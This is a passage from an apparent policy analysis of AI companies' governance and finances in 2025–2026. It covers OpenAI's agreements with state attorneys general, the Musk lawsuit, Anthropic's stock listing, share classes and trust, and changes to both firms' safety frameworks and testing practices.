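The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which his office and OpenAI signed on 27 October, contains most of the detailed terms. Delaware obtained similar commitments as a condition of not objecting to the restructuring. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of its directors, has the most direct power over OpenAI's models.

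| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit's board and both attorneys general |
| Releases | The committee can require safeguards and halt a release | The committee, the nonprofit under its contract with the company, and both attorneys general |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The nonprofit, by replacing directors, and both attorneys general |
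| Observation | The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the directors' information | The chair, the nonprofit and both attorneys general |
| Notice | The nonprofit tells California at least 21 days before it agrees to certain major changes | California's attorney general |

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general can represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries. The memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it.

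The 21-day notice covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission, the loss of the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, and a move out of California. It gives Bonta time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and go to court, but it doesn't give him a veto. He also gets meetings with nonprofit directors twice a year and with senior managers at least four times a year. His promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information.

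The nonprofit's board could still give up control. The nonprofit keeps its rights only while it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the board decide whether to part with them. The directors would have to justify that decision under their legal duty to the mission, and Bonta would probably get notice of it as a change of control. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement had many gaps.

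### How strong is the safety committee?

The committee can demand further safeguards or stop a model's release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", in the Delaware department's words. OpenAI sets those thresholds in its own safety framework, so the committee can block a model even if the company's managers test it and find that it is below all of them. The company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its safety and security practices.

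The nonprofit's board had given the committee its authority on 15 September 2024, about two weeks before the funding round. The attorneys general mainly made that authority harder to remove. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's meetings. He should therefore have much better information than the directors who learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The committee can also use its power with less disruption than the directors caused in 2023, because employees are much less likely to threaten to leave over a month's delay to one model than over the dismissal of a chief executive.

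Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. By then the committee had held its authority for more than a year. A committee can influence a company without formally overruling it, for example if managers add safeguards they expect it to ask for. But the memorandum does not require the committee to publish its decisions, so when OpenAI holds back a model, outsiders may not learn whether the committee insisted on it or the managers chose to wait.

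The committee is also less separate from the company than the structure suggests. Delaware required only two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. The other directors may serve on both boards, which lets them oversee decisions they helped make. They must take annual training on their duties to each board. The nonprofit must tell California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require it to give notice before replacing the committee's members.

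The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. Directors under the ordinary duty must balance interests, so they could reject the safeguard in the earlier example because shareholders would lose 6, but OpenAI's directors may not use that reason. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the first plan, called the rule a "critical foundational requirement" and noted that the attorneys general treat all the committee's actions as safety and security issues.

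A director could still justify considering money by appealing to the mission. OpenAI has argued since 2019 that building AGI for humanity's benefit takes a great deal of capital, so the director could argue that a delay that reduces revenue harms the mission. It is also less clear whether the rule covers decisions that never reach the committee. If managers refuse chips to safety researchers, as they did to the Superalignment team, they might call it ordinary budgeting.

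### Who can sue a public benefit corporation?

Most of the people a public benefit corporation is supposed to benefit cannot sue it for neglecting its purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

At a valuation of $852 billion, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $17 billion. A listing would lower the minimum stake needed to sue from that amount to $2 million, which a modest charitable foundation could afford. Until then, a suit needs support from investors on the scale of SoftBank or Microsoft, which are unlikely to object that OpenAI puts too much weight on profit.

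Shareholders who can sue still face a legal standard that is lenient toward directors. A court upholds the directors' decision, even if they could have struck a better balance, as long as they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors who read a safety report, discussed it for an hour and then gave the public benefit very little weight would probably meet that standard. A plaintiff would need evidence, such as minutes or emails, that the directors never considered the public.

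A charity controls OpenAI, and state attorneys general supervise charities. A public benefit corporation without a charity above it, such as Anthropic, has no attorney general in the same role. But attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties. They can decline to act, and it is difficult for anyone else to act in their place. According to Fortune (2025), the judge in the March 2025 ruling found that neither Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million, nor his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, one of its former directors, could sue over alleged self-dealing at OpenAI.

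### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk still had his claim as a donor, in which he argued that OpenAI had accepted his money for a charitable purpose and then used it to build a business. Only two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial in April 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims shortly before, and the court had left several competition claims for a second phase. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted the court to restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation and remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman.

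Expert witnesses disagreed about whether OpenAI had served its charity well. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, saw no problem with the for-profit company. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, one point in its favour was that it had generated around $200 billion for the nonprofit. This answers the complaint that the charity lost money, but not Musk's broader complaint that it abandoned its purpose.

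On 18 May 2026, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim for breach of trust, and they concluded that he had known of the conduct since as early as 2021, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, and Musk first sued in 2024. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, put the time limits first, so the jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had broken a trust.

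The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and said substantial evidence supported it. Musk called it a "calendar technicality". He is right that the court did not decide whether the conversion was lawful. But time limits have a purpose, since investors and employees had relied for years on the structure he attacked. The two attorneys general are best placed to raise the question again, but they have already agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring.

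Musk said he would appeal, and some headlines reported that he had. Normally he could not appeal yet, because other parts of the case were still open, so on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the two claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary written after 10 August, found that the court had not entered one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI did file an appeal that summer, but it concerns alleged theft of data-centre secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

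The undecided claims mostly concern competition, including whether OpenAI unlawfully discouraged its investors from funding rivals. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. In July she appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. If Musk and OpenAI settle, a court may never rule on whether OpenAI betrayed the charity that founded it.

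## 2026: computing contracts, stock market listings and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's investors wrote their conditions into funding agreements. Anthropic's largest obligations in 2026 were to its compute suppliers, and in November it also took on public shareholders. Fixed contracts, the search for the next investor, paying employees in shares and stock market investors' expectations can all make it more expensive to hold back a model. The figures in Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October and amended a week later, allow a rough estimate of that cost.

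### Contracts worth $895 billion

The Tech Portal reported from the amended filing that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. Estimates based on the October version ranged from about $450 billion to $800 billion because commentators counted different contracts.

The table shows the largest suppliers. Microsoft's amount comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, and the others come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

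| Supplier | Commitment | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Guarantees part of its chip debt |
| Google | About $121 billion | Shareholder, reseller and competitor |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Owns the competing developer xAI |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | Shareholder, reseller and competitor |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | Shareholder, reseller and competitor |

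Anthropic also plans to spend $125–150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. It left these deals out of the total because they don't set a fixed amount.

Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, but PitchBook (2026) reported in June that the SpaceX contract had a 90-day termination clause for both sides. If that clause still applies, about 13% of the total is much easier to cancel than the rest.

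A fixed computing contract makes it more expensive for a developer to delay a model. Suppose a developer rents chips for $100 million a month to run a new model that would earn $150 million a month. If it can cancel the rental, holding the model back for a month costs it $50 million in lost profit. If it has to pay for the chips anyway, the same delay costs it $150 million, even though the model is equally safe or dangerous in both cases. This is partly offset because the developer's safety researchers could use the idle chips that month at almost no extra cost.

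### What six months without a new model would cost

Suppose Anthropic had released no new model for six months from 1 October 2026, when it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its costs were about $17.5 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $10 billion of this, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Other costs were about $5.5 billion.

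The estimate below assumes that half of the $69.8 billion falls due in the six months, that this payment covers all the compute Anthropic needs, and that other costs stay at $5.5 billion a quarter and are all paid in cash. It ignores interest, tax and the reseller fees that Anthropic would save if sales fell. It also leaves out the $10 billion a quarter of compute expenses, because the contract payments already cover that compute. On these assumptions, Anthropic would spend about $46 billion in six months, $35 billion on compute and $11 billion on everything else.

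| Revenue over the six months | Change in cash | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at the third-quarter rate ($33.9 billion) | −$12 billion | $120 billion |
| 30% lower ($23.7 billion) | −$22 billion | $110 billion |
| Half ($17 billion) | −$29 billion | $103 billion |
| None | −$46 billion | $86 billion |

Anthropic could therefore have afforded the pause even before it sold shares to the public. The assumption of steady revenue may be too pessimistic, since revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter even in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz calls a rough patch in which Anthropic struggled against OpenAI. But revenue could also fall, because Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time. Without any revenue, the cash would last about 17 months at this rate of spending, compared with nearly four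 years at the rate of early 2026.

The later commitments are harder to meet. After the first 12 months, Anthropic still owes $825.6 billion, with some contracts running until 2045. The next table spreads this sum evenly over different periods. It assumes that costs other than compute stay at about a third of revenue, as in the third quarter, leaving two-thirds for compute. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year.

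| Years over which Anthropic pays | Compute payments per year | Annual revenue needed to cover all costs | Multiple of the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $118 billion | $177 billion | 2.6 |
| 9 | $92 billion | $138 billion | 2.0 |
| 18 | $46 billion | $69 billion | 1.0 |

Nine years is probably the closest estimate, because the big cloud contracts run for seven to ten years. If Anthropic also pays for the Google and AMD chips that it left out of the total, it needs about $164 billion a year. A company growing by 47% a quarter would double its revenue in six months and easily meet the nine-year target. But if Anthropic's revenue stayed at $67.8 billion, it would lose about $46 billion a year and use up its pre-listing cash in less than three years.

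Under these contracts, Anthropic can delay a model by a few months for more testing much more easily than it can decide that its most capable models are too dangerous to sell at all. It needs the revenue from future models to pay for chips it has already ordered.

### Finding the next investor

A private developer that spends more than it earns has to persuade investors to fund it again every year or so, and they can set new conditions each time, as they did at OpenAI. A stock market listing, by contrast, opens the company to the widest possible range of investors (Fiegerman, 2026), and no single investor is likely to be able to insist on a restructuring.

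A listed company still depends on investors' opinion through its share price. If Anthropic wanted to raise another $50 billion, it would have to sell about 467 million new shares at $107 each, but 833 million at $60. The second sale would leave existing owners with a smaller part of the company than the first. Lenders also watch its prospects. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so bad news could make borrowing more expensive.

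Investors can also learn little from Anthropic's net loss about whether it can afford safeguards. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including a $94 billion accounting adjustment. Anthropic did not spend the $94 billion. The adjustment arose mostly because its convertible notes became a larger liability on paper as its shares gained value.

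Some of Anthropic's new investors are also its suppliers. Along with the public offering, Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which design, make or rent out chips. They gain as shareholders when Anthropic does well and as suppliers when it needs more compute. A long delay between models would hurt them in both roles. However, the $26 billion is small compared with Anthropic's other resources, and Anthropic would probably have found other buyers.

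### Staff who own shares

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees have more at stake than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when they threatened to leave and had a share sale to protect. At the time of the amended filing, Anthropic had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding, each a right to buy one share at a fixed price. At the public offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $147 billion before subtracting what the option holders must pay for them. The company has also set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new equity plan.

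Stock options magnify changes in the share price. An employee with an option to buy a share for $43 gains $40 if the share trades at $83. If the share price then falls by 20%, to $66.40, the gain falls by more than 40%, to $23.40. An engineer who proposes a delay that investors will dislike is therefore asking colleagues to risk a large part of their savings.

Selling shares can also make staff more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most other holders had to wait up to 180 days. An employee who has sold enough to retire can afford to resign over a safety decision and explain why. A threat to take back shares, like the one in OpenAI's exit agreements, is also much weaker once the employee has sold them.

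The founders may have to wait up to a year. Each held between 241 and 246 million shares (including certain options), according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at $83 a share. They have promised to give 80% of their shares to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. This weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, but a founder who hopes to cure diseases with the other $16 billion also has a good reason to protect it.

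### The November listing

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June. On 10 November it set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and eight days later it sold about 980 million shares at $83. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion raised, and shareholders who sold some of their shares received the rest. The offering was the largest on record only if the extra shares that banks have an option to sell are excluded. SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares in June, and that option raised its total to $85.7 billion.

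Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, and had fallen to about $107 by midday in New York (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The opening price valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised that day that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times. He also argued that the listing strengthened the company's finances and, as a result, its resolve.

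He is right about the finances. The public offering and the private sale together bring Anthropic's cash to about $237 billion, if nothing else has changed since September. But the promise lets Anthropic decide when it is confident enough, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the company won't slow down on its own. The day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

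Public shareholders have priced in a lot of growth. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted shares, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Analysts' valuations varied widely. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share and Melius Research set a two-year target of $155, while New Constructs had said in October that the whole company might be worth as little as $144 billion.

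Anthropic warned these buyers in its S-1 that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of the shares. Investors still paid more than the top of the price range. They may believe that safety and profit will rarely conflict at Anthropic, or they may doubt that it will give up much profit when they do. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would make that doubt easier to hold.

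The listing also lowers the stake shareholders need to sue over the public benefit duty. The threshold becomes at most $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects shareholders' questions to matter as much as formal rights like this one. He said in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that a listed company will have to reveal much more about itself. This lets the public see more, though mostly on subjects that affect the share price.

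### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
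| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few special matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% stays the same even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares, so raising money does not weaken their control. They own only about 13% of the shares that carry a claim on profits.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. But the seven are unlikely to check each other very strictly, because they left OpenAI together, have run Anthropic together for more than five years, and include a brother and sister, Dario and Daniela Amodei. A founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for "cause" can lose membership.

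Google and Amazon each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their Class N shares give them almost no say. This is a real protection, but Microsoft had great influence at OpenAI in 2023 without any votes, and Anthropic's cloud suppliers could also use their computers and money to influence the company.

### The trust and the seventh seat

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake in the company would choose part of its board. In late 2023 the trust chose one of five directors, with a plan to increase this to three. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. A spokesperson told TheWrap's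 *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee.

The trust still works only through the board, which now has seven seats. The trust chooses three directors. The holders of Class A and Class F shares elect another three, so the founders can decide those elections with their 50.1%. Dario and Daniela Amodei take two of these three seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but La Nación reports that appointing or removing this person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

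The trust can freely fill only three of the seven board seats. Many reports, including The Tech Portal's, say it elects four directors, which is correct about who nominates them but overstates the trust's power.

Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. As a result, a founder sits on the committee that can in practice deny the trust a board majority.

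Suppose the trustees conclude that a new model is too dangerous to release, and Dario Amodei disagrees. The trustees cannot order a delay. They can ask the board to order one or to dismiss him, and they can replace any of their own three directors who refuse. If the three directors elected with the founders' votes side with Amodei, the seventh director decides. The founders' committee cannot remove that director without the trust's agreement, and the trustees cannot replace them without the committee's.

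The seat might also be empty because the trust and the committee cannot agree. A board normally acts by majority, so a motion to stop the release would fail if it tied three to three, and the managers could go ahead. A tie would also block anything the managers need the board to approve, such as a very large contract. The trust's three directors could use that to bargain, but it is a slow and indirect way to stop a model due for release next week.

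The founders can also overrule the trust, but only together with the employees who hold Class E shares, according to Mowshowitz. Employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which probably favours staff who care about more than their own wealth. But these employees work for the founders and know that their charities will receive more if the share price rises.

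The trustees' expertise also matters. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Its other members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on AI safety. Mowshowitz describes the present trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be very good at noticing that a chief executive is misleading them, but they would need help to judge whether a particular test of a model is convincing.

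The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience of large organisations that manage risk, and Narasimhan's industry must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug.

### When founder control ends

The founders' share has no fixed end date. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a transition begins once the number of founders in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 days in a row. The Class F and Class E shares disappear without payment after another 450 days, so the whole process takes about 18 months. The Los Angeles Times gives about three years, but the International Business Times account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

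Founder control may last longer than both accounts suggest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says that the founders' "successors" count towards the minimum of three. If the founders can keep naming successors, their control could outlast all of them. Even without successors, it would end only after five of the seven founders had left. Mowshowitz expects it to last well past the point when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world, which would be too late for most of the decisions the trust exists to influence.

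Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. Investors could then contest only about a third of the seats each year, and the trust would keep its power to elect most directors.

Under this structure, outside investors who buy Anthropic's shares cannot vote to replace its managers for being too cautious. But it protects safety decisions poorly from the founders, because if they become less cautious, the trust can stop them only with the help of a seventh director whom they had to accept. It also protects those decisions less from financial pressure than from investors' votes, since the founders still have to pay for chips, keep their staff and sell shares at a good price.

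One argument for trusting the founders with this much power is that they know the technology better than the trustees do. Another is that a body that could easily remove them might cause a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. The founders have also made some expensive choices. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replies to a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing several, including delaying the model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's own list includes $500 billion of compute deals and heavy spending on automating AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples cost Anthropic a lot. Those examples show what the founders have been willing to do so far, but the trust is meant to be a safeguard in case that changes.

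### Do developers with less need of investors behave differently?

Anthropic's competitors get their money in different ways, which allows a rough comparison.

| Developer | Main sources of money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers and private investors | Not yet listed |
| Anthropic | Customers, shareholders, lenders and suppliers | Listed in November |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Rockets, satellites, renting out compute, and shareholders | Listed in June |
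| Google | Profits, mainly from advertising | Funds its AI laboratory itself |
| Meta | Profits, mainly from advertising | Funds its AI laboratory itself |

OpenAI also filed a confidential S-1 in June and warned that a listing might take a while, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It has reportedly postponed the listing until 2027. The delay keeps its accounts private for longer, but most of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either listing or reaching AGI, which gives it a financial reason to hurry.

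SpaceX's shares were priced at $135 and rose 19% on their first day of trading. The company can support xAI with its other businesses, one of which now rents compute to Anthropic, so SpaceX earns money from a rival's growth even when its own models sell badly.

Outside investors do not appear to be the main cause of haste. Google and Meta need them least, yet the evidence does not show that these two are the most careful developers. Google hurried Bard out in early 2023 because ChatGPT threatened its advertising business, even though it had enough money to wait. Apple, one of the most profitable companies in the world, came last when Wang and her colleagues compared what companies had published about their White House promises.

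Meta shows how independence from investors can work against safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. Activist shareholders had raised these concerns at its annual meetings for years, but the company pushed back, and its managers could ignore them. The case concerns social media, but a founder's control over votes would work the same way in a dispute about AI.

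Having its own money lets a developer wait but doesn't give it a reason to. Google and Meta still compete for users, and they can lose them to a faster rival however large their profits are. A parent company may also be less patient than its finances allow, since its managers decide each year whether the laboratory deserves its budget.

Comparing five companies that differ in so many ways cannot show how much their funding matters. Anthropic may provide a clearer test over the next few years, because the same founders now run it with about $105 billion more than they had before the listing. If the need for money was making them hurry, they should now spend longer testing their models. If testing times stay the same or get shorter, the hurry is more likely to come from competition for customers or the founders' own wish to be first.

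## Has attention to safety weakened? The evidence from 2024 to 2026

Signs of how much attention a developer gives to safety include the time it spends testing a model, the wording of its commitments, the documents it publishes about each model, and the share of staff and compute it gives to safety work. If attention has weakened since 2024, at least some of these should have changed, but each can mislead.

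| What would count as weaker attention | Main evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Less testing time before release | Anonymous staff and testers | Automated tests can do more in a day |
| Looser written commitments | Dated versions of each framework | A company may keep a loose promise and break a strict one |
| Later or thinner documents | Publication dates and outside indexes | A long document can omit the important facts |
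| A smaller share of staff and compute | Occasional leaks | The share can fall while the total rises |

If a developer's safety team grows from 50 of 500 employees to 200 of 5,000, four times as many people work on safety, but their share of the staff falls from 10% to 4%. Neither figure shows whether the team is large enough for the danger, which also grows as models improve. Developers do not normally publish such figures, and the best-documented case, in which OpenAI refused chips to its Superalignment team, dates from 2023 and 2024. Developers' written commitments are much easier to compare.

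### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, allows the company to lower its own requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

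OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards can achieve less when a rival is careless. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help to make a weapon, and a rival's model without safeguards would help all of them. If OpenAI's model refuses, most of them can use the rival's. The argument is weaker if some would never find the rival's model, or if OpenAI's model is better at the task.

The conditions rule out a spiral in which two companies keep undercutting each other, because OpenAI must keep stronger safeguards than its rival. But they let the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. If safeguards could be scored out of 10 and OpenAI's stood at 8, one rival at 2 could justify a drop to 3. OpenAI would decide for itself whether that drop increased the overall risk.

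OpenAI also takes its rivals into account in ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the safeguards for each new model that reaches a danger threshold. To judge whether those safeguards are sufficient, the group considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI's executives can then accept or reject the group's recommendation.

In the same version, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a danger it must test for. Fortune (2025) described this as a move from mandatory testing for disinformation to voluntary consideration. OpenAI said the framework covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion does not fit its criteria. It planned to handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse instead.

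Other parts of the framework stayed the same or became stricter. A model with "High" capability still needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI also created a separate category for AI systems that speed up AI research and added a separate report on how well its safeguards work.

### Anthropic narrows its promise to delay

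Anthropic made a larger change when the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version makes any promise to delay depend on what competitors are doing. The table is based on the policy's July 2026 revision.

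| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have, or will soon have, such a model can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
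| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anthropic has no clear lead, and a close competitor lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row may well be the most likely case, since several developers sell models of similar ability. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. The first two promises apply only if there is "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, so Anthropic has not promised to wait when it is unsure.

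Even a clear lead may be too short. If Anthropic were five months ahead and a safeguard took eight months to build, the promise would lapse before the safeguard was ready. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

"Highly capable" is also a demanding threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so systems that normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year would have to improve by a factor of 81. In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

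A model could be very dangerous without meeting this definition, for example by helping people with basic scientific training build known biological weapons. To address that danger, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections, which include filters on the model's answers and controls on who can use the model without those filters. It no longer promises to stop if these protections prove inadequate.

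### Is the new promise weaker or more honest?

Anthropic says it loosened its promise because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The same reasoning appears in Polborn's 2025 model, where the danger depends only on the least careful player. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it made the change in anticipation.

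The argument assumes that Anthropic's restraint would not make others more careful. That may be wrong, since Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that a credible commitment to caution can sometimes lead competitors to slow down. A conditional promise could have a similar effect, because competitors would know that Anthropic would match their safeguards. But the promise would work only if the companies could show each other what safeguards they have.

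Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, blames the companies for the competition they now cite. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He argues that they stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His argument is a reason to give a company little credit for citing the race, but it is not evidence that pausing alone would now be safer.

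Anthropic's defenders can point out that the old promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. If it would have abandoned the promise under pressure anyway, the new wording gives outsiders a more accurate idea of what it will do. But the old wording had some value, because an executive who wanted to go ahead without the required safeguards first had to change a published policy. Now a safety researcher who wants a delay must show that the situation is one in which Anthropic has promised to delay, or persuade the executives to wait anyway.

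The third version also introduced a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what dangers remain and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. This lets the trust object in some of the cases where Anthropic no longer promises to wait. But the board only needs to consult the trust before changing the rule.

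Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but did not restore the original promise. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

Earlier revisions had loosened the policy in smaller ways. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached that level. In May it stopped requiring its third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. But the March revision also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

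According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some companies have made their pledges depend on what competitors do. However, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, a risk similar to the one that OpenAI had removed from its own.

### Testing time and late documents

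The claim that testing has become shorter rests mainly on anonymous accounts from inside and around OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, reported that staff and outside groups recently had only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones.

The account draws on eight sources, and testers know how long OpenAI gave them, so it is good evidence that deadlines became tighter. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI did less testing overall, because outside testers cannot know how much testing the company did without them, and OpenAI has not published records that would let anyone compare the total hours for GPT-4 with those for later models.

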